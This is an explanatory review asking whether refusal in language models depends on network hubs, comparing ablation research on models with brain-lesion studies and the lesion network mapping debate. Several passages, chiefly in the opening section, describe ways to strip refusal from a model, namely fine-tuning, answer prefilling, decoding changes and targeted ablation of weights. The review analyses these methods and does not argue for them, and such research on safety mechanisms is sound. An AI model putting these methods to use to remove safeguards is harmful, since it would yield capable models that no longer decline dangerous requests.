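# Do refusal and other safety behaviours in language models depend on network hubs?

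## What would it mean for refusal to depend on a hub?

Refusal is when a language model declines a request as harmful, such as a request for working malware. Developers train chat models to do this before release. Refusal is the most studied of the *safety behaviours*, a term that covers any trained restraint in a model. It is also easy to remove. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the ways to remove it: training the model further on a handful of examples, supplying the first words of its answer, or changing the rule for picking each next word.

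Refusal may be easy to remove because it sits in one small part of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In experiments that transplanted parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in two families of models, a relatively small subset carried a disproportionate share of the refusal behaviour. But the ease of removal would fit equally well if refusal depended on a hub, a part that many other abilities also need, and failed because the hub failed. Observing refusal alone can't distinguish these explanations, so one has to test whether other abilities fail with it.

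The difference matters in practice because anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can remove parts of the model. If a small part handles only refusal, an attacker can remove it and keep an otherwise fully capable model. But if refusal depends on a part that reasoning or fluent writing also needs, removing that part would also take away much of the ability the attacker wanted.

### Inside a transformer

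Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position in the text the network keeps a running vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. The network consists of layers, one after another, and every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

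h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the contributions of the two halves of layer k. Because each component only adds to the sum, it can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The first half of a layer consists of *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head gives weights to the positions it can draw on and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. Several heads work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The second half, the feed-forward part or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It uses the stream's numbers to compute how active each of a much larger set of units, the *MLP neurons*, should be, then converts their activity into an addition to the stream.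 Roughly speaking, MLPs transform the information that heads bring in and retrieve stored facts. A *component* is any part that researchers can change separately, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

A single neuron rarely represents a single idea. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. This is one reason many researchers look instead for *directions*, which are fixed combinations of a model's internal values that rise and fall with a concept. One example is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

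Language models usually learn to refuse late in training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the network to predict huge amounts of text and does not teach it to refuse requests. Orgad and colleagues found some refusal in pretrained Qwen models, but suspect that those models had already had some safety training. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate sample answers, some of which decline harmful requests. Preference training, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form, teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often follows.

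These stages change more than the refusals a user sees. Orgad and colleagues took copies of OLMo-3-7B saved after each stage and tried to reduce harmful answers by deleting parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, this worked largely because the model refused more, and the effect collapsed once they disabled refusal. From DPO onward, they could directly damage the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

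Fine-tuning, ablation and jailbreaks can all undo refusal, but they change different things. Fine-tuning trains the model further and may change all of its weights; the experimenter usually does not choose which. *Ablation* removes or silences a chosen component, or a direction in the model's activity, without further training. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion. A jailbreak, in the narrow sense, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the input, for instance by rewording the request. (Orgad and colleagues also count fine-tuning as a jailbreak.) Researchers often score the result as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after the intervention. Only ablation directly tests a particular place in the network. A jailbreak alone shows that some input gets past refusal, but very little about which parts of the network refusal depends on.

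### Degree, modules and two kinds of hub

Network science describes a brain, a cell's chemistry or a language model as a set of *nodes* with *edges* between them. In a brain, the nodes are usually regions and the edges are bundles of nerve fibres. In a transformer, the nodes can be heads, MLPs or directions, and an edge is a flow of information from one node to a later one. A *module* is a group of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the network. A node's *degree* is the number or total strength of its edges. A *hub* is a node with unusually many or unusually important edges.

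Connections are harder to count in a transformer than in a brain. Every component adds to the same stream and every later component reads from it, so a wiring diagram connects nearly every component to all later ones, and any early component would qualify as a hub. An edge has to mean something stronger, such as a measured effect of one component on another, and different measures may identify different hubs.

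Degree also leaves out where the connections go. For this there is the *participation coefficient*, which Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, used to sort the molecules in the metabolism of twelve organisms:

P = 1 − Σ (k_m / k)²

In this formula, k is the node's total number of links, k_m is the number that go into module m, and the sum runs over all modules. For a node with 12 links all in one module, the sum is (12/12)² = 1, so P = 0. If 4 links go into each of three modules, the sum is 3 × (4/12)² = 1/3, so P ≈ 0.67, the maximum for a network of three modules. The maximum for two modules is 0.5, and P comes near 1 only when links spread evenly over a great many modules.

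Both of these nodes have degree 12, but they are different kinds of hub. A *provincial hub* has most of its links within its own module, while a *connector hub* has links to many modules. Guimerà and Amaral put the boundary at P = 0.30, and Sporns, Honey and Kötter (2007), in *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks*, used the same cutoff for the cortex of cats and macaques. The cutoff is a convention, and moving one link can change how a node is classified. A node with 10 links in its own module and one in each of two others has P ≈ 0.29 and counts as provincial. If one of those 10 links moves to one of the other two modules, the split becomes 9, 2 and 1, P rises to about 0.40, and the node counts as a connector.

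Losing a connector hub should have different effects from losing a provincial hub. Sporns and colleagues deleted regions one at a time from the wiring diagram of the macaque cortex. Deleting a connector hub left the clusters of regions further apart and more separate from one another. Deleting a provincial hub, such as the visual area V4, made the cluster around it somewhat less cohesive. These deletions couldn't show effects on behaviour, but studies of patients with hub damage can. In metabolic networks, Guimerà and Amaral found that evolution had conserved provincial hubs less faithfully than certain molecules that bridge modules with only a few links. They suggest that other pathways inside the module may back up a provincial hub, so that losing it does only local harm, and less of it than losing one of these bridging molecules, despite the hub's many links.

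The claim that refusal depends on a hub is ambiguous unless the kind of hub is specified. Losing a connector hub should damage a wide range of abilities, while the damage from losing a provincial hub should be mostly limited to refusal and closely related behaviours.

### What a lesion can prove

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component. To test sufficiency, they copy its activity from a run in which the behaviour occurs into a run in which it otherwise would not, or they add a direction to the stream and check whether the behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that removing and adding activity can both push a network into states outside its normal range. The behaviour may then fail because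 the activity is abnormal, regardless of what the removed part did. Control interventions, such as removing a random set of parts of the same size, help detect this.

*Selectivity* is how far an intervention changes the behaviour under study while leaving other abilities intact. *Methods matter* explains that neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a lesion impairs function A and spares function B, and a double dissociation when a lesion elsewhere does the reverse. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation in language models. They zeroed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters, choosing ones that supported harmful answers but mattered little for benign tasks. The model then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and could still refuse. When they impaired refusal instead, the model could still produce harmful answers. Zeroing an equal number of random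 parameters had no comparable effect.

The selectivity was good but not perfect. Instruction following dropped more than any other general ability, and the altered models refused innocent questions about money more often. Orgad and colleagues also note that the deleted parameters are not sufficient on their own, since a model that keeps only those parameters collapses.

Even if damage to one part of a system removes a single function and spares the rest, this does not prove that the function was located in that part. Jonas and Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a chip that ran early video games and that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of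 another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. By the usual reasoning, those transistors would be specific to that game, but engineers know that the chip does not work that way.

The chip has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the operation that is missing. Removing a transistor can therefore stop one of the three games and spare the other two, even though other programs that weren't tested may need the same transistor. Any ablation of refusal that seems to leave other abilities intact could mislead in the same way, because researchers can test only some of a model's abilities.

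Research on brain damage gives further reasons for caution. Damage in one place can disturb a function by affecting a distant region, as *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* discusses. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, explain why the effects of strokes can be misread. When an ability requires several regions to cooperate, damage to any one of them can produce the same symptom, so the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. For example, damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, causes difficulty in producing speech, but patients with this difficulty do not necessarily have damage there, as some researchers assumed after the discovery. When either of two regions can support an ability alone, damage to one may produce no symptom, and a researcher who looks no further will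 wrongly conclude that the region has nothing to do with the ability.

This problem is easier to avoid in language models. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so the damage that matters comes mixed with damage that doesn't, whereas an experimenter can remove exactly one component from a model, put it back and try the next. Still, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) shows with a worked counterexample that an intervention can succeed by a route that bypasses the computation the unmodified model uses. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure in the model that matters for it.

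In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain what experimenters may conclude from intervening on a model. If changing the activity in a layer changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Claims to have found where refusal is located deserve some suspicion too.

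### Four accounts of refusal

A small part of a language model could contribute to refusal in any of four ways. It could be a *specialist*, whose loss harms only one function. It could be an *integrator*, which many functions rely on. It could be one of several redundant parts, each able to sustain refusal when another is lost. Or it could be a *gate*, which starts one behaviour by triggering later components.

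The gate closely resembles what biologists call a *command neuron*, a neuron both necessary and sufficient to start a given behaviour. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes a group of candidate command neurons in young zebrafish. Activating a single one could start hunting without any prey present, and destroying the cells impaired real hunting. According to the paper, the cells link the sight of prey to other circuits that coordinate the hunting movements, but in larger nervous systems single neurons will seldom be necessary for a behaviour because others can stand in for them. A gate in a large language model might likewise be a group of components or have backups.

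| Account | Role of the small part | Refusal after its removal | Other abilities after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Does the work of refusing and little else | Falls sharply | Stay intact |
| Integrator | Serves refusal along with many other functions | Falls | Many of them fall too |
| Redundant parts | Can sustain refusal, as can several other parts | Hardly changes until the other parts go as well | Stay intact, unless the part has other work |
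| Gate | Triggers the later components that produce a refusal | Falls sharply | Stay intact, including the recognition of harm |

The rows for the specialist and the gate look almost alike, and a test of general abilities will not distinguish them. The difference is in whether the components around the missing part still work. If the part was a gate, the model should still be able to judge that a request is harmful when asked, and the later components should still produce a refusal if something else activates them. Artificially activating a gate should also make the model refuse harmless requests, though activating a specialist might do the same.

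Mixtures are also possible, such as an integrator that feeds a gate. Refusal could also need a chain of components, each of them necessary, so that ablating any one would disable refusal. Because ablation would work at several places, a researcher could easily mistake the chain for many independent supports.

A gate can look very much like a provincial hub. Suppose that a dozen components each detect some kind of harm (weapons, fraud, hate speech) and all feed one component, which in turn drives the components that word a refusal. That central component has many links, nearly all within the module that deals with harmful requests, so its degree is high and its P is close to 0. Removing it would stop the module from working but affect almost nothing else in the model, and in that sense refusal would depend on a hub. But a provincial hub is defined by its pattern of links, so it may not be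 a gate if other routes in its module can replace it. A gate also doesn't have to be a hub, because it is defined by what it causes and could work with only two links, one in and one out.

Showing that refusal is easy to remove does not establish which of the four accounts is right, because three of them predict it. A small, well-aimed cut should abolish refusal if it hits a specialist, an integrator or a gate. Under the redundancy account, refusal should survive as long as the cut misses some of the copies, though further training could weaken all the copies at once.

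"Small" also means something different for each kind of change. An ablation may alter only a few parameters. Fine-tuning on a few examples uses little data but may shift every weight in the model. Removing one direction affects a single dimension of the activations, but removing it at every layer alters the input to every later component. To tell the accounts apart, a study has to measure which other abilities fell and how far, whether the model still recognizes harm, and whether a random change of the same size would have had as large an effect.

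## What happens when a hub in the brain is damaged?

When a stroke, tumour or surgery damages a hub in someone's brain, neuropsychologists can test which abilities that person has lost. If the kind of hub matters, damage to a connector hub, which has links to many modules, should impair many abilities, and damage to a provincial hub should impair few. These patients can also show whether people can lose restraint but keep their intelligence, which is the closest human parallel to a language model that has lost its ability to refuse.

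### Random and targeted loss

The idea that hubs are weak points comes from network science. In 2000 Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared two kinds of simulated network, one in which most nodes had about the same number of links and one in which a few nodes had very many. They removed nodes at random or starting with the most connected, and measured how many steps separated the remaining nodes. In the network with dominant hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random made almost no difference, because nearly all the nodes had few links. Removing the most connected 5% doubled the distance. In the more even network, both methods had about the same effect.

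The brain also has hubs, and it shows a version of the same pattern. Crossley, Mechelli and colleagues (2014), in *The hubs of the human connectome …*, used scans of 56 healthy people to trace the nerve fibres between 401 brain regions. They then deleted regions from this map and measured its *global efficiency*, which is high when only a few steps separate most pairs of regions. When they deleted regions at random, the map kept its efficiency almost as well as a network with randomly placed links. When they deleted the regions with the most links first, it lost efficiency faster than the random network did.

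Degree is a poor guide, though, to which regions hold the network together. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) used a finer map of 998 cortical regions, averaged over five people. When they deleted regions at random, the map stayed in one piece until almost nothing was left. When they deleted regions in order of degree, they still had to remove about three quarters of them to break it up. When they deleted regions in order of *betweenness centrality*, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other regions run through a given region, the map began to split after only 164 deletions.

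They then shuffled the links, keeping each region's number of links unchanged. The shuffled networks stayed connected until more than 700 regions had been removed, even when the most central were removed first. So the original network's weakness came from how its links were arranged. A region that connects otherwise separate parts of the brain can matter more than one with many links.

Alstott and colleagues also simulated cortical activity before and after a lesion. Each lesion removed 50 neighbouring regions, about 5% of the cortical surface. They then counted how many *functional connections* changed among the surviving regions. Two regions have a functional connection when their activity rises and falls together, whether or not a nerve fibre joins them directly. A lesion centred on the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the brain, changed about 26,000 functional connections,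 while one in the visual cortex changed about 1,600.

These simulations can't show how the damage would affect a person's abilities. The sequential deletions also remove far more than most injuries do, since a stroke may destroy one hub and leave all the others intact.

Disease may nevertheless resemble targeted loss more than random loss. Crossley and colleagues combined 392 brain-scan studies of 26 disorders, from schizophrenia to Parkinson's disease, covering 9,874 patients. On average, patients had lost grey matter disproportionately in high-degree regions. The researchers propose two reasons. Hubs use more energy and have longer connections, which may make them easier to damage. Hub damage may also be more likely to cause symptoms, so people with damage elsewhere would less often become patients. The second reason depends on hub damage being unusually harmful, and testing that requires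 patients whose damage is in known places.

### Patients with damage to hubs

David Warren of the University of Iowa and his colleagues made the most direct comparison between kinds of hub. They objected to defining hubs by degree because degree depends heavily on the size of a region's system. A region in a large system can have many connections even if it does little for the rest of the brain. They instead used resting-state scans, which record brain activity while a person has no task to do, and looked for regions whose activity tracked several systems. This is the idea behind the participation coefficient. They picked six such regions as their target hubs.

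The team then searched a registry of neurological patients and found 19 people with damage to one of these six regions (University of Iowa, 2014). For comparison, they found 11 people with damage to one of two regions that counted as hubs only by their number of connections. All 30 had taken long-term tests in nine domains of cognition and behaviour.

The first group had significant impairments, on average, in all nine areas: orientation and attention, perception, memory, language, movement, reasoning, executive functions (such as planning), emotional functions and adaptive functions. The second group had significant impairments only in the last three.

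In a group of only 11 patients, real impairments can fail to reach statistical significance, so the count of nine impaired domains against three could exaggerate the difference. But the team also compared the two groups directly, and the first did significantly worse in seven of the nine domains, all except perception and emotional functions. This is better evidence that its impairments were broader. The samples are still small, with about three patients for each target hub, and the result can't show what any one of the six regions does.

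It is also unclear why the lesions impaired so many abilities. The team's method favoured places where several systems lie close together. A lesion there could impair many abilities because the region coordinates them, or because the lesion spills over into several specialized regions. The region would be an integrator only in the first case.

A much larger study from 2021 gives some reason to doubt that the hub regions themselves are responsible. Justin Reber and colleagues tested two cohorts, of 402 and 102 patients with focal brain damage. They measured how much each lesion had damaged grey matter with a high participation coefficient and white matter through which many connections pass. (Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter contains the fibres that link them.) Damage to this white matter was associated with general cognitive impairment. Damage to the grey-matter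 hubs had a weaker and less consistent association, and six other measures of grey-matter hubs gave similar results.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Warren's team picked extreme cases and counted how many domains were impaired, while Reber's team included lesions wherever they fell and measured general impairment. Strokes and surgery also usually damage both grey and white matter, so some of Warren's patients may have lost passing fibres as well as a hub. Still, Reber's cohorts together are almost 17 times the size of Warren's sample, and their results suggest that cutting shared connections can do more harm than destroying a well-connected region. Experiments on language models could mislead in a similar way if removing one component also disturbs a channel that many others use.

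Hwang, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, looked for the same effect in the thalamus, a much smaller structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex. Some parts of the thalamus connect with many cortical networks, while others connect with few. The researchers compared 20 patients with damage only to the thalamus with 21 patients who had lesions of similar size elsewhere in the brain.

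The thalamic patients did worse than the comparison patients on four of ten tests. The gap was largest on a test that requires switching between numbers and letters. On average, the thalamic patients scored 2.15 standard deviations below the population norm on this test, while the comparison patients scored 0.3 above it. Twelve of the 20 thalamic patients had impairments in more than two cognitive domains. Their lesions overlapped at one site, towards the front and middle of the left thalamus, that was undamaged in the other eight.

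Hwang and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Patients with broad impairments did not have larger lesions, and their lesions did not touch more of the thalamus's anatomical subdivisions. To check that these patients weren't simply worse off overall, the researchers compared them with 145 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and whose average scores were about as bad. Eleven of the 12 thalamic patients failed more tests than the comparison group's results would predict for their average score, so their impairment wasn't just a severe version of a narrow deficit.

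Sites whose damage caused broad impairment had higher participation coefficients than sites whose damage caused little or none, but the difference was modest and the two sets of values overlapped heavily. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions was 16 percentage points, and 11 points when the researchers repeated the analysis on a second set of scans. The thalamic site is on the left side of the brain, which usually dominates in language, and six of the ten tests use words. The thalamic patients were not significantly worse at copying a complex figure or drawing it from memory. Some of the apparent impairment across several domains could therefore be a single impairment that affects every test involving words.

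All of these patients took their tests well after their injuries (at least three months in Hwang's study), which gave their brains time to adapt. In 2023 Zsuzsanna Kocsis and colleagues studied the first minutes after a hub is lost. Two patients needed an operation that disconnected the left anterior temporal lobe, which many researchers consider a hub for the meanings of words. Electrodes recorded activity elsewhere in the brain while the patients listened to speech, minutes before and after the disconnection. Activity in frontal and auditory regions changed within minutes, as one would expect if they had been relying on the hub. Some of the changes also looked like rapid but incomplete compensation.

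Two patients are a very small sample, but the result affects how to interpret every lesion study. If a patient does well a year after losing a hub, the brain may never have needed it, or may have since learned to work without it. A language model with fixed weights can't relearn after an ablation, so experimenters can test it before any such recovery, though its later components may still respond differently once an earlier one is gone.

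### Losing restraint and keeping intelligence

Warren's second group had a narrower kind of loss. On average, these patients were significantly impaired in emotional functions and in adaptive functions (roughly, the ability to manage everyday life), but not in memory, language or reasoning. Neurologists had described individual patients like these long before the participation coefficient existed.

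The best-known modern case is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant in his thirties when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with much of the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes) on both sides. Afterwards he still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests and showed no impairment on standard tests of memory and language. But he went into business with a disreputable partner against everyone's advice and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another, and his marriage ended, as did his next one.

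EVR still knew how people ought to behave. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social and moral problems in 1991, and he did as well as healthy people or better. He could say what a sensible person would do in a situation but fail to do it when he was in one himself. Similarly, a language model that lost a gate between detecting harm and refusing would still detect that a request was harmful but fail to refuse it.

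The same damage early in life has a different result. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had roughly normal basic cognitive abilities, but they lied and stole and did not change when punished. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Anderson's group concluded that the early damage had kept them from learning social and moral rules. So the same region may be needed for learning restraint as well as for exercising it, and damage that occurs in adulthood can show only its role in exercising restraint.

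EVR's loss was less selective than his intelligence test scores make it look. Besides losing restraint, he could spend hours on trivial choices such as where to eat, and he planned badly even when nothing moral was at stake. Damage to a brain region that handles many kinds of decisions would explain this better than damage to one specialised for restraint. His restraint is also only loosely comparable to refusal in language models, which is a trained response to other people's requests. EVR harmed mainly himself, and no one reports that he would do whatever he was told. Finally, case reports favour striking patients, so they can show that brain damage can impair some abilities while sparing others, but not how often it does.

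The ventromedial prefrontal cortex belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that are most active when a person is not busy with an outside task. Many studies that rank regions by degree have put parts of this network among the brain's main hubs. EVR's losses would fit damage to something close to a provincial hub, a region with many links inside one large system. Nobody mapped EVR's own connections, so this is only an inference from the location of the damage.

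Some patients who lose restraint have no damage in this region. In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues collected 17 published cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in all 17 people. But Darby's group found that all 17 damaged sites normally have functional connections to the same regions, which earlier studies had linked to moral judgement and to weighing the value of choices. Lesions that cause four other syndromes did not show this pattern. A further 23 cases, in which the link between lesion and crime was less certain, gave similar results.

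If this is right, human restraint depends on a network, and damage to many different parts of it can impair restraint, so looking for one critical spot would be a mistake. But the claim relies on a method called *lesion network mapping*, and neuroscientists have been arguing since January 2026 about whether it works.

### How lesion network mapping can find the same network every time

Lesion network mapping tries to explain why damage in different places can cause the same symptom. A researcher marks the location of each lesion in a group of patients who share a symptom. Patients rarely have scans from before their injury, so the researcher uses scans from healthy people, often 1,000 of them, to find the regions where activity normally varies together with activity at the damaged spot. This produces a connectivity map for each patient. The researcher combines the maps, looks for regions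 that appear in most of them, and takes those regions to form the network behind the symptom.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the whole procedure reduces to a short formula:

LNM = Σ (M × C)

C is the table of normal functional connections, with one row and one column for each brain region. M is the table of lesions, with one row per patient and a 1 wherever that patient has damage (or a fraction, when a lesion covers several regions). Multiplying M by C selects the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the sum adds those rows together. C is the same for every disease. When the lesions cover every region about equally, the result is the sum of all the rows of C, which gives the degree of each region.

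A small example shows the problem. Suppose a brain has one hub, H, and four other regions, P, Q, R and S. Each of the four has a connection of strength 0.6 with H and 0.1 with each of the other three. If one disease comes from lesions in P and Q, adding their two rows, ignoring each region's connection with itself, gives 1.2 for H, 0.2 each for R and S, and 0.1 each for P and Q. If a second disease comes from lesions in R and S, the sum for H is again 1.2, and no other region gets more than 0.2. H therefore has the highest value in both maps, even though the diseases share no damaged region and neither damages H.

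Real maps behave much like this. Maps made from ten scattered lesions correlated with the degree map at above 0.44 (a perfect match would be 1), and maps made from 20 to 25, a typical number for these studies, correlated at above 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues moved the lesions from several published studies to random places in the brain and obtained maps that correlated with the originals at between 0.73 and 0.95. They also kept the real lesions but scrambled the connections in C while preserving each region's degree. The addiction map still correlated with its original at 0.72, and the autism map at 0.94.

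They then compared 102 published maps from 72 studies with the degree map, and 78 bore a significant resemblance to it. The correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Maps for conditions with no obvious link were also similar to each other. For example, the map for post-traumatic stress disorder and one for cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease had a correlation of 0.73. Where the lesion data were available, nine basic features of C explained an average of 93% of the variation in a map, so little of the variation could be specific to a disease.

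When lesions are clustered, the error is different, and the map mostly reflects where the lesions were. In amnesia, about half the lesions were in the thalamus. The amnesia map correlated only weakly with degree (0.12) but matched the summed connections of the damaged regions almost perfectly, which follows directly from the formula.

Some studies weight each patient's map by the severity of the symptom, to find connections that go with worse symptoms. According to van den Heuvel and colleagues, weighting doesn't solve the problem, because it still combines rows of the same table. The resulting patterns tend to follow the main pattern of variation in C, which itself resembles degree.

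Van den Heuvel and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that hubs lie behind most brain disorders. Dozens of disorders seem to converge on a few highly connected regions, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, but the method would favour high-degree regions even if they had nothing to do with any disorder. Replacing C with a scrambled or entirely artificial table likewise imposes that table's pattern on the results. This objection does not apply to Crossley's finding about hubs and grey-matter loss, because it compares the location of the loss itself with the wiring map.

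### The defence of the method

Researchers who use lesion network mapping replied quickly, and much of their reply was that they already knew about the problem. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that his group deals with it by comparing patients against well-matched groups who share the nonspecific pattern but have different symptoms. Boes also recommends testing whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients, and reports that his lab's maps often add some predictive value.

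Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School reanalysed their own data and concluded that the findings were specific to each disease. In Askham (2026), *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Siddiqi objects that van den Heuvel's team left out the specificity tests that careful studies use, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with those behind others. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues never published a clear guide to these analyses, and that readers could easily miss how important they are.

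Van den Heuvel's team thinks specificity tests add little. A large mixture of lesions from other disorders gives something close to the degree map, so the tests in effect compare a disease map with the degree map, and modest overlap among the lesions is enough to produce a significant difference. The team also tried a stricter comparison against random artificial lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps could not be distinguished from the random-lesion maps even by a lenient standard.

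The best evidence on the other side comes from Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each patient's lesion to a random place in the brain, keeping its size and shape and the amount of overlap between patients, and recomputed the map. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how often each region would turn up by chance. A hub such as the insula often turns up by chance, so the threshold for it is higher than for a poorly connected region.

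With this correction, lesions behind visual deficits were still linked to the visual cortex, those behind amnesia to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex, and those behind stuttering to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. No region remained linked to the lesions behind migraine. As expected of a sound test, none was linked to a random mixture of lesions from ten disorders or to artificial lesions either.

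Cui and colleagues also separated two forms of anosognosia, in which people are unaware of their own paralysis or blindness. The maps for both forms included a region associated with awareness of the body. After the researchers subtracted what the maps shared, the remainder pointed to the movement system for paralysis and the visual system for blindness.

So a corrected version of the method can detect something real, at least in some conditions. Its successes are mostly where one would expect them, since researchers already knew that damage to the visual system impairs vision. They are less reassuring about psychiatric conditions and complex behaviour, for which researchers turned to the method because the lesions showed no clear pattern. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who took no part in the original critique, told Askham that the truth lies somewhere between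 the two camps. Van den Heuvel had not shown that the maps contain no specific information, in Váša's view, but the method has other weaknesses. In a 2020 study, for example, it failed to predict the problems that people had after a stroke.

The critique applies most strongly to sets of lesions like those in Darby's 17 criminal cases. They were scattered, and by van den Heuvel's figures a set of that size would yield a map that substantially resembles degree, whatever symptom the patients shared. Darby's group did compare its cases with lesions behind four other syndromes, so the finding isn't just an uncorrected sum of rows, but the two camps disagree about whether that comparison was enough. The same question applies to a related study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, which used the same approach on 61 lesions and the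 same reference scans that van den Heuvel's team examined. Until someone compares such cases with random lesions, using the method Cui's group used, they are weak evidence that restraint depends on a particular network.

Even a lesion network map that passed every statistical test would not show what causes a symptom. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, points out that the connections in these maps are correlations, so they can't identify which part of a circuit produces a symptom or whether a treatment should stimulate or suppress that part. Hirabayashi proposes using the maps to choose candidate circuits, then switching particular regions, cells and pathways on and off in animals.

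The patients are better evidence than the maps because their abilities were measured directly, without adding up connections in a table. Warren's and Hwang's teams tested people with damage in known places. Both studies suggest that damage to regions linking several systems impairs more abilities than damage to regions that merely have many connections, although Reber's larger cohorts leave open how much of this is due to severed white matter. EVR kept his measured intelligence but ruined his finances. His case makes it plausible that a network can lose a form of restraint while keeping most of its measured abilities, so a language model that stops refusing but still reasons well need not have lost a connector hub.

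## Do language models have hubs, and what fails without them?

Since 2025, several research groups have used methods from brain-network research to look for hubs in language models. They have found small sets of units whose loss ruins a model's general performance, and others whose loss mostly harms one kind of task. But none of these groups seems to have tested refusal, so their results show only the general effects of hub damage.

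### Building a graph from correlated activity

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct search for hubs. They mapped the kind of functional connections that researchers measure with brain scans, but between the numbers in the residual stream.

They gave a model a passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens and recorded the stream at one layer. Each place in the stream's list of numbers, or *coordinate*, takes a new value at every token. A passage of 500 tokens therefore gives a series of 500 values for each coordinate. For every pair of coordinates i and j, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two series:

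r_ij = cov(h_i, h_j) / (s_i × s_j)

Here h_i is the series for coordinate i, s_i is its standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much two series vary together. The correlation is 1 if the two coordinates rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. These correlations are the edges of the graph, and the coordinates with the highest degree are its hubs.

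The coordinates that the paper calls "neurons" are channels of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. All the model's components share these channels, which do no computing of their own. The number of coordinates at each layer is the width of the residual stream, which is 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the ablation experiments, and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest.

The hubs were mostly the same from passage to passage. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs from thousands of passages for two Qwen2.5 models and listed the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of them were also hubs in the graph of every passage, whatever its topic.

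### Silencing the hubs

To test whether the models need these hubs, the researchers set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models to zero while the model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics. They chose the coordinates at random, by highest activity, or by highest degree (the hubs). Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the hubs lowered it most, by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% from the smallest model to the largest.

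These drops must be relative to each model's original score, because drops in percentage points would imply an implausibly low score. In a separate experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored just over 51% after a drop of 11.73%. If that drop was relative, the model started at about 58%, and a relative drop of 57.5% would leave it at about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. If the drops were in percentage points, the model started at about 63% and ended near 5%, far worse than guessing.

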